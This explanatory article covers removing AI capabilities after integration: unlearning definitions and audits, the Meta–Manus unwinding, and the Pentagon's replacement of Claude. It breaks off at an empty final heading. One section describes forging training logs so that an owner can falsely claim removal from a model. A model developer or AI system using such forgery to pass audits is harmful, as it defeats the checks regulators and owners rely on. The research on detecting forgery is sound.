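# Separating an AI capability after it has been merged into another system

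## What does merging an AI capability involve, and what would count as separating it?

A company can acquire an AI capability by buying another company, building a product on a supplier's model, or training its own model on data and outputs that somebody else produced. A capability here is something a system can do, such as repairing a software fault without help. It may sit in program code, a trained model, stored data or employees' knowledge. Sometimes a regulator, a court or a customer later demands that the acquired part be removed. The aim may be to deprive the recipient of the capability or to put the original owner back in business, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

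How fully either aim can be achieved depends first on where the capability went after the deal. Understanding this requires some knowledge of how AI systems fit together.

### The parts of an AI system

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, the model makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, stresses that this process produces the model's internal features and that nobody codes them by hand. As a result, nobody has a list of which weights hold which piece of knowledge.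 A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training.

Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training on very broad data takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model by using the teacher's outputs as training examples. It can be cheap, and it doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones.

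A model by itself turns an input into an output. To make an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps, developers add a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with tools, memory, prompts and a work loop. Manus, whose maker Meta bought, is one such agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "harness" as a synonym for scaffold and includes in it the fixed instructions to the model, the code that routes its tool calls and the code that extracts its answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between stored items that an agent can look up or run, such as memories, skill descriptions and scripts, and the control logic that determines when to use them, when to check a result and when to try again. What an agent can do depends on the model, the stored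 items and the control logic together.

### One acquisition in five steps

Suppose a large software company buys a small firm whose agent repairs code. Luo and colleagues give an example of the skill involved, in which a program stops working because a library it relies on has dropped a function. The agent reproduces the failure and swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere. The full test suite then shows that something else has broken, so the agent undoes the change, writes a small local fix and reruns all the tests. Most of the record of that job is useless elsewhere, but it contains a strategy worth keeping, which is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run targeted tests before the full suite, and roll back if anything else breaks.

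At first, the buyer only runs the firm's product. The strategy is where it was before the sale, in the firm's scaffold and in whatever model that scaffold calls, which may belong to a third company. If the buyer switches the product off, it loses the capability.

Then the buyer's own software starts calling the agent. The strategy still has not moved, but other products now fail if the agent disappears, and traces of its work remain in the buyer's cached answers, log files and the memory of the buyer's other agents. Someone may also copy the strategy into the buyer's own scaffold, either by saving it as a checklist for those agents to consult or by writing a rule that blocks every release until the full test suite passes.

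The third step is to fine-tune the buyer's model on the firm's logs. A log records what the agent had seen, what it did and what happened next. Write $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ for the agent's action at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability that the buyer's model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the same action. Training then looks for weights that minimise

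$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

averaged over the logs. The more probable the model finds the agent's choices, the lower the sum. After this the strategy has left its mark on the buyer's weights, and deleting every log file would not change a single one of them. The buyer might instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that works alongside an unchanged base model. As long as the adapter stays in its own file the buyer can unplug it, but engineers often merge adapters into the base.

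Fourth, the buyer distils the agent. The mathematics can be the same as in fine-tuning on logs, but the buyer is no longer limited to existing records. It gives the agent tasks it chooses and trains a student model on the results, or has the agent correct the student's own attempts. As Luo and colleagues use the term, agent distillation requires the knowledge to remain available to the student after access to the teacher has ended. A buyer that has distilled the agent successfully can therefore lose the original product and still keep much of what it did.

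Studies disagree about how much of a scaffold's effect a model can keep once the scaffold is removed. *Harness-Zero* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to behave as though an optimised scaffold were guiding it, then removed the scaffold. Across 28 behaviour patterns that the scaffold had induced and the base model lacked, the trained model recovered 82.3% on average. But Gai (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, found that scaffolds clearly outperform models trained on their traces, both in simple settings and in competition mathematics, and proved that part of the gap is unavoidable. A scaffold can call a model many times and keep notes between calls, which lets it solve problems that no single pass through a fixed-depth network can solve, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

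The two results conflict less than they seem to. *Harness-Zero* counted behaviours, and its student still ran inside a simpler scaffold, while Gai proved a limit on what the weights can do in a single pass. A buyer with decent scaffolding of its own would presumably be closer to the *Harness-Zero* case. But some of the capability stays in the software, and a buyer that loses the firm's scaffold has to rebuild that part.

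Last, the buyer absorbs the staff, which changes no files. The engineers know why the strategy works and which alternatives failed, and they could rewrite the scaffold from scratch, given time. The firm they left still has its name, its code and perhaps its contracts, but nobody to maintain the product.

### Four standards of separation

An order to separate the firm from the buyer could mean any of four things, here in rising order of strictness:

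1. **Cut access.** The buyer can no longer run or call the firm's product.
2. **Suppression.** The buyer's systems no longer show the acquired behaviour, though the knowledge behind it may remain.
3. **Removal.** The asset's influence is gone, so that the buyer's systems match systems that never had it.
4. **Restoration.** The original owner works again as a business on its own.

Cutting access is enough if the buyer only ran the product. It deals with most of what followed from calling the agent, except the residue and any copied rules, but it doesn't affect the fine-tuned weights, the distilled student or the staff. Restoration is the strictest standard because it requires people, working code, customers and supplier contracts all at once. However, the acquired firm could reopen and trade while the buyer kept using a distilled copy of its agent, so an authority that wants to restore the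 firm and remove the capability from the buyer has to order both.

People confuse suppression with removal more than any other pair, partly because researchers call both "unlearning", but achieving one does not achieve the other. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. Removal aims to eliminate the effect of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression aims to keep certain content out of a model's outputs, either by altering the model to make that content less likely or by adding a filter around it.

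Suppression falls short of removal because the information can remain in the weights and may resurface. A filter adds to the problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains what the model was supposed to lose. Similarly, a filter that stopped the buyer's products from using the firm's debugging strategy would need a working description of that strategy.

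A developer can also remove every copy of some material from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still get a model that produces very similar material, because models generalise from the data that remains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers used no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw him on request because it had learned from personal photographs in which he happened to appear.

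Reproducing a failure before fixing it is ordinary good practice, and it is common in public code and textbooks. After a forced separation, a buyer that retrained without the firm's logs might therefore end up with a model that debugs in much the same way. The buyer would still have fully met the removal standard, which covers only the asset's contribution, because a model that had never seen the logs would debug that way too. An authority that wants the buyer to be unable to do the task is asking for something different, and possibly for more than the buyer gained from the deal.

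### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine-learning researchers have made the removal standard precise, at least for training data. Let $D$ be everything a model was trained on. The forget set $D_f$ is the part whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ is everything else. Let $A$ be the training procedure, so that $A(D)$ is the original model, and let $U$ be an unlearning procedure applied to it. Unlearning is exact when

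$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \quad \text{and} \quad A(D_r)$$

have the same probability distribution. The model on the right is the retrained reference, trained from the start on the full data minus the forget set.

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Initial weights and the order of the data vary between runs, so two developers who train on $D_r$ will get different models, and there is no single correct set of weights to check against. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that giving the same answers as the reference on a finite list of prompts does not meet the definition.

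Retraining from scratch trivially meets the standard for separation, but it is very expensive. The only known exact methods for the kinds of models in use today involve retraining all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a paper on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition. Achille, Kearns and colleagues write in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) that a retrained model also usually behaves differently enough from the old one to disrupt other software that depends on it.

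Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement from "the same distribution" to "close". The usual measure has two parameters, ε and δ. Let $X$ be the unlearned model and $Y$ the retrained reference. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. With both parameters at zero this is exact unlearning. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart. With ε at 50 the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, which is no constraint at all. Achille and colleagues describe the same divide as one between deterministic removal, where the developer can say that the data categorically did not affect the model, and probabilistic removal, where the effect is essentially zero. Many popular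 methods come with no guarantee of either kind.

Training in stages makes it even harder to match a model retrained without the data to be removed, known as the forget set. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% depending on the order. They concluded that a method that uses only the forget set, without information about the model's training history, cannot in general reproduce the retrained model. This conclusion does not extend to methods that also use the retained data. A buyer that fine-tuned a model on an acquired firm's logs and then continued training it has this kind of staged history, with the acquired data somewhere in the middle.

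### Why one finished model cannot prove removal

Suppose the buyer gives an inspector a set of weights and says the firm's logs no longer influence them. The inspector cannot confirm this from the weights alone, for two reasons.

The definition concerns the distribution of models a procedure produces, so a single model cannot show that it is met. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a test that uses repeated runs. The auditor secretly picks half of a pool of candidate data batches at random, trains a model on those and the retained data, and has the unlearning procedure remove the chosen batches. It then tries to guess from the resulting model which batches were chosen. If unlearning works, the guesses should be hardly better than chance. Over many repetitions, the score gives a lower bound on ε, and for methods without guarantees this bound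 frequently exceeded 50 or 60. A high bound refutes a claim of unlearning, but a low bound does not prove it. The auditor must also be able to rerun both training and unlearning, which an outside inspector of a commercial model can rarely do.

The other, more fundamental reason is that different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step averages over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can produce almost the same average. An owner could therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains a disputed example with one that has nearly the same average, and present a plausible history in which the example never appears, without changing the model. They compare this to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. When one friend wants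 a brick back, the builder points to an identical brick from somebody else and leaves the castle alone. They conclude that the only claim anyone can audit is that the owner ran a particular procedure, under outside scrutiny.

Faking the log is harder than that suggests. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that a verifier can catch existing forgeries by recomputing the training steps. The forgeries' errors are often orders of magnitude larger than normal hardware noise. So training records can support a claim that can't be established from the finished weights.

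### Where the boundary lies

All of this concerns a single model, but by the end of the five steps the buyer has much more than a model. Xu and colleagues offer a framework for systems with many parts. Applying it means identifying what the request is meant to remove and what must survive, which components the request covers, where in them the target sits, what the intervention changes, and what claim the tests then support. Each claim applies within a boundary. A model-level claim covers weights, adapters and checkpoints. A system-level claim also covers the stored and external material included in the request, and the routes by which that material could affect behaviour. With a boundary-limited claim, the operator acknowledges being unable to change or verify some of what the request covers.

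Suppose the buyer retrains its model without the firm's logs and announces that the agent is gone. That is at best a model-level claim, because the cached answers, the saved checklist and the rule about releases remain. A system-level claim would require the buyer to deal with each of them and then test the product end to end. If a contractor holds a backup that the buyer cannot inspect, the claim is boundary-limited, and under the framework a letter from the contractor confirming deletion does not change that. The buyer also cannot turn the result into a pass by later shrinking the boundary to exclude a component that failed its test or was never tested.

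Xu and colleagues also want the tests repeated over time, since a later update can restore the target. Even if the system passes every test, the results are evidence of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested.

The framework's list of components includes models, caches, memories, tools and agents, but not staff. A buyer could therefore pass all of these tests while still employing the firm's engineers. The framework also has no test for whether the firm can do business again.

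## Can an acquired agent business be taken back out of its buyer?

Staff and customers, which the technical tests leave out, mattered a great deal when China ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI agent that does research, coding and other office work with little supervision. Meta bought the agent's maker in December 2025, spent the next four months connecting Manus to its own products, and then had to reverse the purchase. By October 2026 Manus was an independent company again and had raised new money, but it is much harder to establish what Meta kept.

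### The purchase and the order

Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). According to *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus*, one reason for the move was access to models such as Anthropic's Claude, which are not available in China.

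The sale closed on 29 December 2025. Meta did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at more than $2 billion. Meta said Manus would "deliver general-purpose agents across our consumer and business products". Meta also planned to keep selling the Manus subscription, and Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, said the deal would not change how the company worked day to day. Manus's own business therefore kept running, which made it far easier to detach later.

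The most visible integration was in Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run advertising on Meta's platforms. Some advertisers saw prompts for Manus from 17 February 2026, and by 21 February Meta had added a shortcut to the tool's menu, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The shortcut opened a page on Manus's own website, so Meta could remove the shortcut by deleting a link. But Meta also began building Manus technology into its chatbots and into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. How far that work got, and whether engineers copied any of Manus's code to do it, does not seem to be public.

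Chinese officials had announced a review of the deal in January, so Meta did much of this while the review was under way. A hold-separate order, which makes merging firms keep their businesses apart during a review, is meant to prevent that. In March, the authorities stopped two of Manus's three founders from leaving China. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. O'Melveny says this was the first time China had ordered a completed deal reversed under its 2021 foreign investment security rules.

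Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

### What China asked for

The order is a single sentence and gives no reasons. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), mentions the prohibition and the revocation, but not code, data, models or staff.

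The underlying rules allow more than a transfer of shares. According to Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, the authorities can make the parties sell assets, unwind a transaction or return to the position they were in before it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) infers that the regulator was particularly worried about Manus's technology (including its methods for coordinating several models), large amounts of data with links to China, and skilled people. If he is right, the order's stated remedy fits its purpose poorly, because Meta could give back every share and still have all three.

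The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported a more specific demand. Khushi, summarising the Journal's report for Reuters on 27 April, wrote that Beijing had given the companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, including by removing any data or technology "previously transferred from Meta". The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* gives a different version of the same report, in which the transferred data and technology had to be removed from Meta's systems.

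The two versions could mean opposite things. On a literal reading of the Reuters text, the material had come from Meta, so Manus would have to purge it. In The Decoder's version, Meta would have to purge what it had received, which would be harder and, unlike the first, would deprive Meta of something. The Decoder's version better fits the regulator's apparent worry about technology leaving China, but the published order does not settle which is right. The phrase "Chinese assets" was also unclear. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* pointed out that the lawyers had to work out what it covered for a company incorporated in Singapore.

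### The parts of an agent product

Suppose a customer asks Manus for a market report. The scaffold sends the request to a language model, with prompts that contain planning instructions and a list of available tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, and the scaffold carries it out on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software inside a data centre. Connectors let the agent use the customer's accounts with other services, such as Gmail or the code-hosting site GitHub. The cycle repeats until the report is ready. The customer's account then holds the report and a record of the task.

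Manus mainly owned the scaffold, the prompts, the logs and the customer relationships, and it had a team that knew how to improve them. It relied on outside models, and it had run on Amazon's cloud since its launch, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2025). By the time of the sale, its customers' tasks had created more than 80 million virtual computers, according to PPC Land, but these are disposable.

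The parts differ a good deal in how easily a buyer can give them up:

| Part | Can the buyer switch it off? | Can the seller get it back? | What might the buyer keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Yes, if it runs as a separate service; much harder if engineers have copied parts into other products | Yes, it is code | Copied code and the design |
| Prompts | Yes, by deleting the files | Yes, they are text | Close paraphrases |
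| Virtual machines | Yes | No need, because a cloud provider can supply new ones | Files saved from them |
| Connectors | Yes, by revoking access | Yes, though users may have to authorise them again | Data that has already passed through |
| Outside models | Yes, by ending access | Yes, if the supplier will deal with the seller | Nothing that belonged to the seller |
| User logs | Yes, for every copy it can find | Yes, if privacy law allows | Weights trained on them |
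| Staff | It can bar them from its systems | Only if they agree to go | Whatever their colleagues learned |

Almost everything the seller needs to trade again is easy to return, because it is either a file or a service that can be rented. For the same reason, it is difficult to take these things away from the buyer. Returning a copy of the code or the logs does not delete the buyer's copy.

### The firewall in June

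Meta started the separation at the beginning of June by barring Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopping Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects. Fan and Griffin reported this in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (Bloomberg, 11 June), citing people familiar with the matter. They also described an internal memo in which Meta said it was "sunsetting" Manus and told employees not to start new work on it.

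Manus still offered its users connections to Meta's Ads Manager and Instagram that week. PPC Land took this as a reason to doubt how complete the separation was, but it is weak evidence, because Manus offered connections to Gmail and GitHub in the same way without having merged with Google. Meta had also opened its customers' advertising accounts to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in April, so an independent Manus could reasonably have had the same access as any other outside agent.

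A more important instruction in the memo told Meta's staff to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems. Fan and Griffin do not describe what those projects contained. They may have been ordinary work, such as reports and half-built websites, which Meta's employees would have been entitled to keep under any supplier's terms. But a project on an agent platform can also include the instructions and sequence of steps that made the agent do the job well, and moving it would transfer some of that know-how to Meta just before the firewall cut off access to Manus. A regulator that wanted to remove Manus's technology from Meta would have needed to inspect these projects before the move, and there is no public sign that one did.

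### The deletion in August

On 11 August, Manus announced its return to independence and said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day of the acquisition. It attributed the deletion to the separation from Meta and to regulatory requirements in jurisdictions it did not name. The deletion took place on 23 and 24 August, Singapore time. Other users could continue without interruption.

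According to Manus' help page *Service Change Overview* (2026), what affected users lost depended on when they had joined and whether they had changed their account details. People who had joined before the acquisition, and had not changed their email address or other account details since, kept their accounts but lost their connectors and every task they had created or updated since the acquisition. People who had joined or changed their details under Meta's ownership lost their accounts as well. Manus also cancelled the subscriptions that affected users had started in that period, refunded part of the price, and gave those users free membership until the deletion began.

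However, all affected users could make a backup first and restore it afterwards. For example, a user in an affected region might have joined in March 2026 and had Manus make a set of slides. On 24 August, neither the account nor the slides would have been on Manus's service. From 25 August, with no deadline, the user could upload the backup files, first the account and then the task, and Manus would have both again.

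This procedure was probably meant to change the legal basis on which Manus held the data, since it would make no sense as a way to remove information from Manus. Before the deletion, Manus had data it had collected as part of Meta, and afterwards it had data that users had chosen to give to an independent company. Cancelling the subscriptions fits this explanation, because it ended contracts that customers had made during Meta's ownership. Manus has not explained its reasoning in any detail, so this is an inference.

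It is also unclear whether the deletion was connected to Beijing's reported demand. The cut-off date would fit an order to restore the company to its earlier state. But Manus did not offer its agent in China, and said it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. It gave the backup deadline in US Eastern, Central European and Singapore time, which suggests that many of the affected users lived in those time zones. The regulatory requirements may therefore have come from outside China.

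Whatever its purpose, the deletion removed some of Manus's records from its time under Meta but did little to remove anything of Manus's from Meta. Manus kept its software and the data of unaffected users from the same eight months. It did not mention in either notice any copies that Meta might hold. Deleting the logs would not have undone any training on them, and it could have made later removal harder. Many unlearning methods need the data that the model is meant to forget, and an auditor would want the original records to compare with Meta's training data.

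### What Meta may have kept

There appears to be no public evidence either way on whether Meta trained models on Manus's data. Meta had about five months to do so between the purchase and the firewall, and an agent's logs are valuable training material. But the reports of integration are about software and customers. UDLAP's *Meta Is Preparing to Have to Undo Its Manus Acquisition*, for example, describes Meta integrating Manus's technology and millions of paying users into its own systems, which it could do without training. Settling the question would require Meta's training records.

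On 8 September, two weeks after the deletion, Meta launched its own agent, Muse. Each user's Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that also holds the user's data, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Manus also uses virtual computers, so some of Muse may have come from the acquisition.

The public evidence for a connection between Manus and Muse is thin. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a product "long in development" that uses Meta's own latest models, whereas Manus had relied on models from other companies. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, reports that Meta stepped up its in-house work on agents after the Manus deal fell apart, and that Muse came out of this effort. The two accounts are compatible. A separate virtual machine is also a fairly obvious way to give an agent a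 computer without giving it access to the user's own, so Meta could have thought of it without buying Manus.

What Meta's employees learned is even harder to trace. They had used Manus for internal projects, and Manus's staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. Someone who has watched an agent fail at a task and seen how its developers fixed the problem can use that lesson without copying any code. The firewall stopped employees from learning more this way, but it couldn't remove what they already knew.

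### The outcome against the four standards

Meta largely met the standard for cutting access in June. The evidence comes from unnamed sources and a leaked memo, but it is specific and consistent with Manus's later return to independence. The remaining connectors matter little, for the reasons above.

**Suppression.** Meta's systems kept acting as agents, and no published order required them to stop. Such an order would have had to cover much more than Manus. While the deal was in trouble, an open-source agent called OpenClaw gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Losing Manus could deprive Meta of a particular product and a head start, but not of the general ability to build agents.

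**Removal.** Nobody has shown publicly that Meta met this standard. The Journal's sources described a demand to remove technology and data, but neither Meta nor the NDRC appears to have published an account of what Meta deleted or how anyone checked. A confidential inspection may have taken place, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta kept Manus's code.

Any copy that Meta kept has been losing value. In early October Manus released version 2.0 with a new scaffold, and Deutscher reports that the company promised it would use 23.2% fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process, and run more than 28% faster on some tasks. Meta would have had only the earlier design, without the team that replaced it. Losing an agent's developers may therefore hurt a buyer more than losing the files.

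**Restoration.** On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which had all invested before the sale, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus did not disclose a valuation, but Deutscher cites a September Bloomberg report of an expected $4 billion valuation, about double what Meta had offered. The company plans to hire in China and abroad.

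Several circumstances made this separation easier. Meta had kept the subscription service running, so customers had a working product throughout. Manus could rent the models and computers it needed. The founders wanted the company back and had looked into raising about $1 billion to buy it. Demand was also growing quickly. AsiaOne cites a June report by The Information that Manus's annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, up from $100 million at the time of the acquisition. If Meta had closed the service and moved Manus's engineers to other teams, the same order would have returned little more than the code and the brand name to the founders.

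Still, the company that emerged differs from the one Meta bought. Most of its revenue growth came while Meta owned it, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that growth came from Meta's distribution. The ownership has also changed. Manus's earlier investors had already received their proceeds from the sale, so those that returned in October made new investments. AsiaOne does not list Benchmark, the American venture firm that supplied $75 million in 2025, among the participants. Nor does it give the new investors' stakes or the terms on which Meta gave up its own. In June, Manus was considering a joint-venture structure incorporated in China to prepare for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the listing process would not begin before 2027.

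## Can a supplier's model be removed from a system built around it?

Manus recovered quickly partly because it could keep renting its language models. But a customer that rents a model may have to give it up after building other work around it. This happened to the US Department of Defense in 2026, when it ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude models. Switching to other companies' models took about seven months. Finding out where Claude was in use, rebuilding what people had fitted to it and approving the replacements took much longer than changing the model itself.

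### The order and its deadline

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

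Civilian agencies mostly cut access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models by the end of the following week. Agencies could restore access just as easily. After the court suspended the directives, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

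The military had more to remove. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using the products on defence work by the same deadline. Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could apply for exemptions, but only for critical operations with no workable alternative.

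Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second, almost identical memo of 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, probably because the court's injunction took effect that day. The injunction blocked the designation but left the department free to change suppliers.

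The lawsuits had little effect on the removal. The California court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation under another law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither ruling required the department to keep Claude.

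### What depended on Claude

The department used Claude through other companies' platforms. One of the most important was Palantir's Maven Smart System, software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent.

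Suppose an analyst asks such a system to summarise a hundred field reports. The software collects the reports the analyst is allowed to see and adds instructions about what to look for and how to lay out the answer. It sends this to an endpoint, the network address where a model receives requests. The software then checks the format of the model's answer and shows it to the analyst, who decides how far to trust it.

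An engineer can redirect the software to another model's endpoint in minutes if that model is already installed on the classified network. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing and swapping models was simple. But the host has to make the change. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the copies of Claude on military systems were static and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut them down. An order addressed only to Anthropic could have stopped the supply of new models, but the installed copies would have kept running.

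**Prompts and workflows.** People adjust prompts by trial and error until a particular model does what they want, and another model may respond differently to the same prompts. For example, it might add a friendly sentence above a table, causing software that accepts only a table to fail. Small differences also add up over a long workflow. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole workflow succeeds about 90% of the time. If a new model with the old prompts succeeds at each step 95% of the time, this falls to about 60%. Someone therefore has to retest every workflow and repair many of them.

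Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its own product, according to a March Reuters report in Air Force Times. Developers elsewhere in the department complained that they would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Those who had saved their instructions as text might not lose everything, because they could use the text as a starting point for the next version, but they would have to redo the tuning.

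**Code that Claude wrote.** An ordinary program can run without its author, even if the author was a model. The parts of Maven that called Claude had to change, but a function that Claude Code had written to sort records, for example, would work as before. Developers had used Claude Code widely, and they mainly lost its help with later changes, which they then had to make by hand or with a tool they knew less well.

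Any replacement had to pass security tests and an independent evaluation before military use. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with set baselines and with human answers. Approval can be slow, and Kahn says even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes many months. But the department would have had to do some of this work even if it had stayed with Anthropic. Developers can't patch Claude like conventional software, so every upgrade is a new model. The department and its cloud providers tested each one before approving it.

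**Operators' habits.** People who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users were most at risk because they had built the most customised workflows. Engineers cannot update these habits. They fade as people get used to the new model, but until then people may trust answers they should check.

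The department and its contractors had to find these dependencies before they could deal with them. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it has licensed sends requests to Claude. In April, the defence manufacturer General Atomics used its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) to pass the requirement on to its suppliers and tell them to review all its orders. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies could also find it hard to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. A firm that has kept a list of its models and where it uses each one can skip most of this search.

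### The forecasts and what happened

In March 2026, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the military contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, if the department had started then, it would finish between March and September 2027. In June, it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

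But on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the move was about 90% complete. He said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work.

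In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, while the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before. Both claims can be true, since the Pentagon could have stopped using it during that week. The BBC's sources are harder to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had moved months earlier. Perhaps most of Maven's users had moved and a few functions had not, or perhaps Palantir had kept Claude available as a fallback. Michael had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic, but the BBC's sources were anonymous, and nobody seems to have published a technical record that would settle it. Either way, the whole change took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement, about a month longer than he had allowed.

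Saunders's estimate was much too long, at least for Maven. One plausible reason is that he was describing replacing one system with another, whereas the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it. Another is that other suppliers were ready to step in. OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by early March the department was bringing in xAI too, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

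The department also runs its own approval process, which most customers don't, so it could move the replacements to the front of the queue or accept more risk without persuading an outside regulator. There is no public account of whether it shortened any tests. Saunders's figure might be more accurate for a hospital or bank that had to replace a model inside a regulated product.

Seven months also probably overstates how long the engineering took. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May, about seven weeks after the second memo.

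### Whether the work suffered

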